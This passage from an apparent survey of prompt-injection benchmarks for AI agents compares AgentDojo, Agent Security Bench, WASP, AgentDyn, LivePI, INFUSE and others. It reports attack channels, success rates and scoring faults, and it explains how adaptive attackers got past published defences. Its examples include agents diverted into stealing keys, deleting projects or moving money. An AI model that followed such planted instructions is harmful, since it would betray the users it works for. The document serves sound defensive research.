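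AgentDojo replaced the prepared results with simulated accounts in which the agent has to work out the steps itself. This made the user tasks much harder. No model completed more than 66% of them even without an attack, and for most models the completion rate was 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack. The standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, but the rate varied widely. It was 92% in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads. The attack never succeeded on one travel task, which required the agent to make an expensive booking and also email out personal information, because the agent often did only one of the two.

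Debenedetti and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew. Knowing both the user's name and the model raised the success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, but a wrong guess at either cut the rate by about half.

A tool filter worked especially well among the defences Debenedetti and colleagues tried. The agent chooses the tools it will need before it reads any outside content, and the application removes the others. An agent that has chosen only a tool for reading email then can't send any, even if the content it reads tells it to. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it would fail when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attacker's, as they were in 17% of their test cases.

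*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is broader, testing 13 models in 10 scenarios, from finance to autonomous driving, with 400 attack tools. The often-quoted highest average success rate, 84.30%, is for attacks that combine direct injection, indirect injection and tampering with the agent's memory. Indirect injection alone succeeded 27.55% of the time. The attacker in this benchmark can also add tools to the agent's toolkit, which a stranger who sends an email can't do. None of the three defences against indirect injection lowered the average success rate by more than about three percentage points.

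Zhang and colleagues combined usefulness and security in a single score. If *U* is the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack and *ASR* is the attack success rate, the score is

*U* × (1 − *ASR*).

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, shows why they wanted such a score. Indirect injection worked on it only 4.8% of the time, one of the best results in the study, but the model completed none of the ordinary tasks, so it scores zero. However, the score can hide poor security. An agent that completes every task but falls for half the attacks gets 50%, the same as an agent that completes half the tasks and falls for none, even though the first would be riskier to trust with a bank account.

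### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

The injected task that only partly succeeded in AgentDojo raises the more general question of how far an agent has to go before an attack counts. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures two stages of an attack separately. Its agents browse working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of the forum Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write posts and comments but can't change the page around them. The attacker has 21 possible goals, such as deleting the victim's project or changing the email address on their account, and Evtimov and colleagues checked by hand that each could be achieved.

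The first measure counts an attack as soon as the agent leaves the user's task and starts on the attacker's, while the second counts it only if the attacker gets what they wanted. Agents started on the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but finished it in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1, for example, started in 85.7% and finished in 16.7%.

The second number alone could make the agent look safer than it is. It is low mostly because o1 finished only about one in five of the tasks it started for the attacker. If an agent were diverted just as often but finished nine out of ten, the attacker's success rate would be 77%. Evtimov and colleagues expected that more capable agents could be less secure for this reason, unless developers also made them harder to divert.

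Publishing only the first number has the opposite problem, because an agent that clicks one wrong link counts the same as one that deletes a project. Publishing both rates shows whether a low figure means the agent resisted the attack or was unable to carry it out.

### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

By early 2026 several defences had almost perfect scores on AgentDojo. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspected that this was partly because of the tasks. When a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, the agent can plan both steps in advance, reading a file and sending money, and a defence can block any other action. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way.

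AgentDyn has 60 user tasks set in online shopping, software projects and daily life, and all of them need such changes. Each also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. The agent has to follow that instruction and ignore the attacker's. Combining the user tasks with 28 injected tasks gives 560 cases. An average task takes about 7 steps and involves 3 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

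The table gives results for seven of the ten defences. All used GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, a separate model trained to resist injection.

| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Separate detector discards suspicious content | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
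| PIGuard | Separate detector, stricter in practice | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | Agent picks its tools before reading outside text | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program first | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks each departure from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model itself | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

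On AgentDojo, CaMeL had combined an attack success rate near zero with high utility. Here it stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so it did no better than an assistant that refuses everything. The tool filter failed as Debenedetti and colleagues had predicted, by removing tools the agent later needed. PIGuard could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. Meta SecAlign did best overall, though its attack success rate was more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo.

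CaMeL may still be useful despite these results. Every task in AgentDyn needs a change of plan, while AgentDojo has too few such tasks, and a real user's requests presumably fall somewhere in between. A company whose agent only pays invoices that the user names might do well with a fixed plan.

AgentDyn is also better evidence about usefulness than about security. Li, Wen and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack and concentrated on somewhat older models, because developers had probably trained the newer ones on that attack. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They also had to tell the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because many runs otherwise stopped there. In a real product, such a question might have exposed the attack.

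### Real accounts

Tests on simulated accounts can miss weaknesses that come from how a product is put together. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) therefore tests OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, on a real virtual machine. The agent has working email, three chat services, web access and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all controlled by the researchers. The 169 cases cover seven channels through which an attacker could reach the agent and five attacker goals, such as switching off the firewall or transferring money. A language model judged the runs, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects such as sent mail and transaction records.

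Overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied much more by channel. Attacks sent as group chat messages succeeded every time against all five models, even when the sender had never been authorised to talk to the agent. Attacks sent by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, and those using a web page with a tutorial never succeeded against four of the five models.

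Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result to OpenClaw's code, which labelled emails and web pages as tool results but labelled messages from any group member as coming from the user. The model therefore received an attacker's messages as if its user had sent them. Training the model to resist injected text would not reliably fix this, and a test that fed it the same messages as tool results would have missed the flaw.

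The overall rates depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 of 169 cases, and 15 of those were in group chats. Zhao and colleagues report five groups of channels, and weighting them equally would raise the rate for Opus 4.6 from 10.7% to about 30%. Neither average suits every user, because the right weights depend on which channels a user has connected. Attacks through links to code repositories also succeeded often, in at least two of four cases against every model, but four cases are too few for a reliable rate. Zhao and colleagues ran each case once.

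### Long documents

Length matters too, since an attack that makes up a large part of a short input may be easier to notice than the same attack in a forty-page document. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of Open-Prompt-Injection's five authors, tested this idea with inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Models had to review papers, screen résumés, review code and summarise email threads. Each task has one synthetic and one real-world dataset. The model reads the whole input at once and uses no tools.

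Attacks on a version of Meta SecAlign with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) succeeded 0% of the time on Open-Prompt-Injection, 1% on InjecAgent, 0% on AgentDojo and 78% on LongPIBench. With PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the injected passage, the attack success rate was 0% on each of the three older sets and 45% on LongPIBench. Among the detectors, DataSentinel raised a false alarm on every clean paper, and another missed every attack on all four tasks.

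Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers say they used the same attack throughout the comparison, but in their own tests without any defence, that attack succeeded about 65% of the time on the long documents, not the 98% reported in the comparison. The higher figure is consistent with a stronger attack that they wrote themselves. They also ran a controlled experiment on length and found that adding harmless text has an effect, though they don't know why.

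LongPIBench measures how often a model gives the attacker's preferred answer when there is no attack, and other test sets could do the same. GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes that nobody had tampered with, and the same 27% under the simplest attack. Without that baseline, a reader would have thought the attack succeeded 27% of the time, when it had not raised the approval rate at all. The strongest hand-written attack reached 89% on the same task. On the more recent GPT-5.6, that attack averaged 61% across all four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no attack.

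### Forty long tasks at the command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set for agents that work at a computer's command line. Its 40 tasks include fixing faulty programs, organising files and setting up servers. The agent types one command at a time on an isolated machine and can read, write, download or install whatever the task needs. The 56 attack scenarios include stealing passwords and keys, creating administrator accounts and planting altered software. An attack can be in a file's contents or name, a settings file, an archive or a command's output.

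Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models in 41,824 runs with an attack, 26,220 of them without any added defence. They scored each run both with code, which checked for concrete traces such as a changed password file, and with a language model, which read the record and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Without an added defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when scored by the language model and 15.4% when scored by the code.

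The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap enough to use on tens of thousands of records but isn't an especially good judge. On a sample of runs that people also judged, its agreement with them was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A committee of three models reached 0.92. GPT-4o-mini tended to miss successful attacks, so the 19.6% is more likely to be too low than too high.

#### Capability and robustness

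BIPIA and AgentDojo found that more capable models were easier to attack. In Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate first rose with capability and then fell, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the strongest models refusing more often. INFUSE found no reliable pattern. Across its models, scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning correlated only weakly with attack success rates (−0.28, where −1 would mean that higher scores always came with proportionately lower success rates). Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano, and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4.

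GPT-5's result shows how a model's capability can help an attacker. It often treated the planted instruction as a normal part of the task and carried it out along with the rest. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, so the work would have looked successful to most users.

The lowest rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because the model repeatedly reached the study's per-run cost limit before finishing. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness, and the rate was 11.4% under the code-based check.

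Attacks tended to succeed more often against models whose ordinary runs took more steps. But for any one model, longer runs were no more likely than shorter ones to end in a successful attack, so the difference between models may have some cause other than extra steps giving an attack more chances.

#### Refusals and safety classifiers

No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of the runs. Roughly four in five attacks failed, almost all for other reasons. The agent may have recognised the instruction and ignored it, never read it, or tried to follow it and failed. Counting refusals would therefore show a developer almost nothing about how often a product resists injection.

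To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues chose 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents did badly, and ran five models on them. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers designed to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, reduced this only to about 44%. They were not designed to detect this kind of attack. An instruction to copy a file to a server is not harmful in itself, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it.

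Simply telling the agent not to follow instructions in what it reads worked much better, lowering the rate to 14.3%. The effect on usefulness varied widely. With the warning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of the user tasks, while Google's Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. The reductions in the rate don't apply to INFUSE as a whole, because the subset consists of cases where agents were already doing badly.

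#### The program around the model

Nguyen and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some might have failed even if repeated in the original program, because a model's behavior varies between runs and they had selected only the successes. Still, such a large drop suggests that success rates in a bare test program are a poor guide to those in a finished product. The ranking of models may also change, since the models most vulnerable in the test program weren't always the ones whose attacks carried over most often.

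### What a fixed set is good for

The great advantage of these sets is that anyone can rerun the same cases. Evtimov and colleagues pointed out that developers often test their models on private benchmarks before release, so outsiders cannot check the results or track them over time. With a public set, a researcher can change only the thing under study. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo this way, running 13 models from six providers through the same four environments with the same scoring rules. Any difference in the results then comes from the models or from chance, not from differences in the attackers' skill.

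Such comparisons hold only for what the set tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them, which covered harmful requests, indirect injection and misguided pursuit of goals. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce. A model that ranks first on an injection benchmark may therefore do badly on tests of other kinds of safety.

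Fixed sets are also good at catching regressions, meaning changes that make a product worse. Suppose a developer runs AgentDojo's 629 cases before and after an update, and the number of successful attacks rises from 13 to 31. The rise, from 2.1% to 4.9%, could be due to chance, but because the cases are identical, the developer can check which ones changed. Suppose 25 attacks that used to fail now succeed, and 7 that used to succeed now fail. If the update had made no difference, those 32 changes would be expected to split evenly, and a split this lopsided would come up by chance only about once in 500 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because many cases share an injected task. The developer can also read the records of the 25 newly successful attacks to find out what went wrong. A red team that tried new attacks each time could not make this case-by-case comparison.

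The same property is the main weakness of a fixed set, apart from the errors that audits have found in some of them, because the attacks don't respond to the defence. Someone developing a filter can run the set, look at the attacks that got through, adjust the filter and repeat until none do. A real attacker whose email was blocked would write a different one.

A system can come to do well on a fixed test set without anyone cheating. Published attacks end up in training data, which is why Li, Wen and colleagues avoided relying on the newest models. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules to protect the particular resources on their test machine, and after that no attack in LivePI succeeded. They say this result applies only to their own attacks. Keeping test cases secret makes them harder to train on, but the attacks still don't adapt to the defenses.

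A fixed test set is therefore much better at showing that a defence fails than that it works. When PIGuard blocks nearly every useful action, or a detector misses every attack on a long document, that is a failure regardless of how other attacks would have fared. But an attack success rate of 0% may mean that the defence has solved the problem or only that it recognises these particular attacks, and rerunning the same cases won't show which.

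## Audits of the test sets

A simple filter is enough to bring AgentDojo's attack success rate down to 0%. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put a second language model between the agent and its tools. Whenever a tool returns something, such as an email or a web page, the second model reads it alongside the user's request, deletes anything meant to make the agent do something unrelated, and passes on the rest. The filter needed no training and used the same short instructions on every benchmark.

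With GPT-4o as the agent and AgentDojo's standard attack, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 57.69% to 0%. Benign utility fell from 83.02% to 74.09%. The loss may be larger, because the paper's appendix lists 67.68% instead of 74.09% for what appears to be the same test. Utility under attack rose from 50.01% to 69.15%, presumably because the agent no longer did the attacker's task.

The filter is evidently a good defence against these attacks, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for other defences to beat. But they also took its perfect score as a sign that the benchmark had become too easy. CaMeL, a far more elaborate defence that needs its own program interpreter, also scores a perfect 0% on AgentDojo, so the benchmark can't show which of the two is more secure. Some attacks that the researchers wrote specifically for the filter got past it.

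The filter probably did not succeed by memorising test cases, since GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and AgentDojo came out in 2024. More likely, the attacks are easy to spot, because most follow a fixed format and current models have seen plenty of text like it. The researchers found a hint of this in InjecAgent. The forceful version of each attack had about doubled the success rate against GPT-4, but against GPT-4o it cut the rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, perhaps because newer training teaches models to ignore blatant commands. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, it still raised the rate, from 69.3% to 93.0%. Comparing models using a single attack is therefore risky, because wording that strengthens an attack against one model can weaken it against another.

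### Errors in scoring

While testing the filter, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults unrelated to the strength of the attacks. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. AgentDojo replaced the bill's items and amounts with the attack text, so no agent could have paid the bill, however well it resisted the attack. Such cases lower utility under attack for every system. The researchers restored the bill and put the attack text after it.

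The revised version of AgentDojo also loosens some checks that had been judged too strict. In a Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague called Alice. The original code required exactly one new message in Alice's inbox. The attacker's task is also to send Alice a message, so an agent that did both failed the user's task in the original version but passes it in the revised one.

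This change corrects an error, because the old check failed an agent for sending two messages even if it had an innocent reason. But the revised check can also count a task as completed when the agent did what the attacker wanted as well, which Debenedetti and colleagues had deliberately ruled out. Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't report how much of the rise in utility came from restoring lost information and how much from the looser checks.

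Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault, which is that it does part of the attacker's work. Its agent first plans at least two steps and chooses tools for each. In one example, the user wants to know whether to invest in a new sector, and the agent chooses a market-data tool and then a portfolio tool. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool, which applies for loans, to both steps. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls that tool. To fix this, the researchers let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's.

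The table compares scores before and after the repairs, with no defence in place. The AgentDojo rows use a different attack from the one that produced the 57.69% figure.

| Benchmark and measure | Model | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | GPT-4o | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | GPT-4o | 34.22% | 34.32% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success rate | GPT-4o | 67.50% | 9.25% |
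| Agent Security Bench, attack success rate | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58% | 52.92% |
| Agent Security Bench, benign utility | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |

The AgentDojo repairs left the attack success rate almost unchanged, but they changed how the defences compare. The filter raised utility under attack from 60.87% to 67.99% on the original version, but only from 72.19% to 72.59% on the revised one. A much cruder defence, which repeats the user's request after each tool result, reached 79.86% but let 22.38% of the attacks succeed. Some of that utility may come from agents that did both the user's task and the attacker's, so the figure means little without the attack success rate.

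Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that most of the original attack success on Agent Security Bench came from the benchmark and not from any weakness in the agent. This is true of GPT-4o but not of Llama 3.3 70B, whose attack success rate fell by less than ten percentage points. The researchers noticed that Llama often calls every available tool at every step. That may be why it keeps calling the attacker's tool even when it isn't forced to.

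Llama's perfect utility score also comes from calling every tool. Even in the repaired benchmark, the tools return the same prepared text whatever input the agent gives them, and a task counts as completed if the agent calls the right tools in any order. An agent could transfer money before checking the balance and still get full marks.

Errors in either measure carry over to Agent Security Bench's combined score for usefulness and security, and correcting them reversed the ranking of two models. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 37% and GPT-4o about 24% on the original figures, but Llama scored about 47% and GPT-4o about 66% on the revised ones.

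The benchmark also counts harmless actions as successful attacks. With the filter in place, GPT-4o's attack success rate on the original version was still 16.33%. The researchers attribute this to attack tools that do nothing harmful, or whose output looks harmless. The filter lets these tools through by design, but the benchmark counts any call to them as a success. InjecAgent has a milder form of the problem, because some of its injected tasks could pass for part of the user's request. In one case, the user asks the agent to read an email about a project, and the injected task is to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. Even a person might not recognise that as an attack without knowing more about the user's job.

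InjecAgent's main fault is that it doesn't measure utility, meaning whether the agent completes the user's task. On InjecAgent, a small model trained to detect injections lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 8.3% to 3.1%, and to zero for the forceful attacks. The same detector cut benign utility from 83.02% to 41.49% on AgentDojo, and from 51.73% to 6.90% on τ-bench, a test of agents in long conversations with users. InjecAgent's results don't show this loss of utility. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 safety benchmarks for agents in their catalogue also measure only safety.

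### One name, several versions

Researchers don't agree on how many cases AgentDojo has. Li and colleagues give the original count of 629. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949, as do Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) in *SecOPD*, a study of how to train models to resist injection.

The extra 320 cases seem to be in the simulated office, which had 240 cases in the first version. The percentages that Bhagwatkar and colleagues report for the office are consistent with 560 cases, which would mean 14 injected tasks for each user task instead of 6. Those 560 cases and the unchanged 389 in the other three environments add up to 949.

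The larger office can lower the overall attack success rate without any change in the agent, because attacks succeed least often there. GPT-4o's 34.22% is the plain average of four rates: 60.63% in Slack, 37.73% in banking, 26.90% in travel and 11.61% in the office. Counting all 949 cases equally would give about 23%. With the original 240 office cases, and assuming the same office rate, it would give about 29%.

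The choice of attack matters even more. Published attack success rates for an undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo include 34.22%, 47.7% (from Debenedetti and colleagues) and 57.69%. The last two both come from the standard attack. A reader can't interpret a figure labelled only "AgentDojo, GPT-4o" without knowing the benchmark version, the attack, the model release and the averaging method. Bhagwatkar and colleagues have added a third, revised version of the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo on a different mixture of cases, with 50 from each of five environments.

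### Instructions from published applications

A benchmark can test the wrong user tasks even if it scores every case correctly. Several of the seven language tasks in Open-Prompt-Injection require an answer from a short list, such as "spam" or "not spam". *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these seven tasks with 30 sets of instructions from custom GPTs, chatbots that people build by writing instructions for ChatGPT. The study combined the 37 user tasks with 185 injected tasks and 21 attack phrasings, making 143,745 queries.

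On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 32.04% of the time on average against the custom GPT instructions, compared with 11.86% against the laboratory tasks. To avoid doing harm, the researchers did not attack any live product. They took instructions that others had already published and ran them on models they chose. They gave the models no tools and counted an attack as successful if the reply addressed the injected task without refusing it. In their printed examples, the attack text directly follows the user's request, with no web page or email around it. The study is therefore evidence about how developers' instructions affect a model, and only indirectly about the safety of real custom GPTs.

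The three main models, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o-mini, were all old or small. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues repeat the test on GPT-5-mini, a newer small model. Attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time on the custom GPT instructions and 6.62% of the time on the laboratory tasks, so the gap is not limited to older models. Overall, attacks also succeeded more often on GPT-5-mini (24.20%) than on GPT-4o-mini (16.64%).

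The gap probably depends more on how open-ended an application is than on whether it is real. One of the most vulnerable custom GPTs was a virtual girlfriend, whose instructions set a personality but no task. It followed an injected instruction to analyse trends in electric car sales. Injections succeeded about 6% of the time against the spam detector, which may answer only "spam" or "not spam". They also rarely succeeded against a custom GPT with the narrow job of converting technical requests into a fixed format. A benchmark could therefore close much of the gap by adding open-ended tasks, without collecting instructions from real products.

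Testing on narrow tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. Cui and colleagues tested SecAlign, a defence that trains the model itself, on Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time on the laboratory tasks but 10.18% of the time on the custom GPT instructions.

The choice of injected tasks also affects the success rate. Of the 185 tasks, 86 were harmless requests that a model would normally accept, and 99 were harmful ones that broke the usage policies of the companies that make the models. On Llama 3 8B, the harmless tasks succeeded 48.44% of the time and the harmful ones 13.29%, because the model's safety training often blocked the harmful requests. Simple attack phrasings succeeded 39.71% of the time, compared with 24.63% for elaborate ones borrowed from jailbreaking. By combining these choices, which readers rarely examine, a benchmark's designers can get almost any average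 between 3.79% and 71.50% for the same model. The lower figure is for harmful tasks in elaborate phrasing against laboratory tasks, and the higher one is for harmless tasks in simple phrasing against custom GPT instructions.

The direction of the differences is more certain than the exact percentages, because the custom GPT instructions had the higher success rate on all four models. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 92% of a sample of 100. An 8% error rate is large compared with a success rate of 6.62%. The laboratory side of the comparison also used only seven tasks, with one user input each.

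### Scoring by yes or no

Wang and colleagues examined five benchmarks in their survey: AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent, BIPIA and Open-Prompt-Injection. By their count, four of the five use a fixed yes-or-no check to decide whether an attack succeeded, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or the output contains a certain string. They expect such checks to miss attacks that succeed in unforeseen ways, making the reported success rates too low.

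Fixed rules can also overcount successful attacks, as with the harmless tool calls in Agent Security Bench. Peng and colleagues found string matching unreliable on SEP, a set of 9,100 text tasks with an injection in each. They kept it as a first screen, then had two language models judge every output that passed, three times each, and counted an attack as successful only if all six verdicts were yes. This removes most false alarms, but a single mistaken "no" discards a real success, so the resulting success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

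To avoid such errors, Wang and colleagues propose that testers judge everything the agent did during the run, not only how it ended. This would catch an agent that started on the attacker's task and then failed for some other reason. But ordinary code can seldom judge a whole run, so testers would need people or language models to do it. For goals with a definite result, such as a payment, a well-written check of the final state is probably still better.

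A yes-or-no score also does not measure how much damage an attack does. Only 2 of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued give serious harms more weight than trivial ones. In the rest, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a large transfer to the wrong account.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues report that none of the five benchmarks has tasks in which the agent must use what it reads to decide what to do next, though the AgentDyn paper found six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. To fill the gap, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI. Its user tasks include choosing between two actions based on a document's contents, copying a value such as an account number into the next step, and following the instructions in a file at the user's request.

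Many of the attacks contain no instruction. For example, if a user tells an agent to cancel an outdoor booking in bad weather, an attacker can plant a false forecast of bad weather, and the agent cancels as the user asked. In tests that used only GPT-4o-mini, two defences that supervise the agent's tool calls, Progent and MELON, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a forbidden tool. They were much less effective against attacks that changed a value or a fact, because the user had allowed the resulting tool call. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than three in ten user tasks when there was no attack.

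It is debatable whether a false forecast is prompt injection. A human assistant who read it would also cancel the booking, and separating instructions from data would not prevent that. The usual remedy for false information is to check the source. A benchmark should report attacks that use false information separately from those that inject instructions, because averaging them lowers a defence's score for missing attacks it was never meant to stop. Tasks where the user authorises the agent to follow a document are a fairer test, because there a defence has to tell wanted instructions from unwanted ones.

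### Do the benchmarks agree?

InjecAgent no longer distinguishes between most current models. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on 50 of its cases, using the forceful attacks because the plain ones almost never worked. Even so, no attack succeeded against ten of the 12. With 50 cases, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so these ten models may differ in ways the benchmark doesn't show. Comparing this ranking with any other reveals little, because ten models are tied.

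This is one reason to be cautious about the study's finding that model rankings on its four safety benchmarks agree no more than they would by chance (agreement of 0.10). Only two of the four, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test prompt injection.

The study's AgentDojo results are also odd. It reports that attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although none of the three failed a single InjecAgent case. Grok 4.20 had the lowest reported rate, 40%, although it did worst on the study's tests of harmful requests and misguided pursuit of goals. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that very capable agents follow every instruction they encounter, including the attacker's. But they calculated these rates by subtracting a "security" score from 1. If that score was already the attack success rate, the reported rates are inverted and the three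 models resisted every attack.

The published paper doesn't show which reading is right, and the main finding depends on the answer. When the AgentDojo column is reversed, the agreement recalculated from the published scores is roughly 0.5, which would rarely happen by chance. Until someone checks the original records, the study is weak evidence that injection benchmarks and other safety benchmarks rank models differently.

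### Which faults can be repaired

Maintainers can repair most of these faults within the format of a fixed test set. They can add attack text alongside the information a task needs instead of replacing that information, let the agent choose its tools, and count an attack only when it achieves something the attacker would want. They can give every attack a user task, so that a defence that deletes too much shows up as a loss of utility. They can add cases for open-ended applications and for tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and AgentDyn has already shown that such tasks are possible. They can also add version numbers with almost no effort.

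Scores from before and after a repair can't be compared, though, so somebody has to rerun the earlier models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reran four. They think only AgentDojo is worth this effort, and advise against using InjecAgent or the scores from Agent Security Bench in future work.

The repairs did not change the result that had made the researchers suspicious. On the revised AgentDojo, their filter still held the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 0.01%, the same as on the original with the same attack. On the revised Agent Security Bench, the rate with the filter fell from 16.33% to 2.58%. The benchmarks now score attacks more accurately, but they still use the same attacks, which the filter easily detects. A harder test would need an attacker who can see what the filter blocks and try something else.

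## Experiments with attackers who adapt

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker whose attempt fails will try something else. They also tend to assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on ciphers. A defence that relies on secrecy stops working once somebody leaks a description of it, and researchers publish most defences against prompt injection in full.

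He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that machine-learning researchers often use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who attacks repeatedly and learns from the results. An attacker of the first kind might know exactly which filter an email assistant has and write a message to get past it, but never be able to test the message. An attacker of the second kind might know nothing about the filter but send fifty messages and notice which ones work.

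### What happened with image classifiers

Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, shows what can go wrong when testers leave out attackers who adapt. An adversarial example is a picture changed very slightly, often too little for a person to notice, that the classifier labels incorrectly. Researchers have proposed many defences, many of which did well against the attacks known at the time.

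Most early defences against adversarial examples failed against attackers who adapted to them. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting such examples in early work, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The defences had made the standard attack programs fail, but the classifiers behind them were still vulnerable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that under the new attacks, six of the seven defended classifiers labelled between 0% and 9% of pictures correctly, and the seventh labelled 55% correctly.

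Researchers then began to test more carefully, and the share of new defences that faced attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, although almost all of these had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own.

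A few defences have withstood attackers who adapt. One is training a classifier on adversarial examples, which makes it more robust. But the method scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### The same pattern in agents

CAISI reported an early official result for an AI agent in January 2025. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

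The red team developed its attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on the rest, so the 81% doesn't come from attacks that work only on the tasks they were written for. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the product a victim uses.

CAISI raised its average success rate from 57% to 80% by repeating its attacks 25 times. Repetition can't help with an attack that the model always ignores, but a new attack might still work. CAISI did not report how long its red team spent, so the 81% shows that the model could be broken but not how much effort that took.

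In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers for most of the 12 had reported success rates near zero. The researchers warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its designers had used. They also think adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse than testing of image defences was ten years earlier.

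### AutoDojo

Experiments like these are hard to repeat, partly because they depend on skilled people. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to make adaptive testing cheap enough for anyone to rerun. A program plays an attacker who can write in at least one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which defence the agent has, and sees only whether attempts succeed. By default, the program gets six rounds to improve each attack. The attack has to work across several users' requests, because a real attacker can't know who will read the review.

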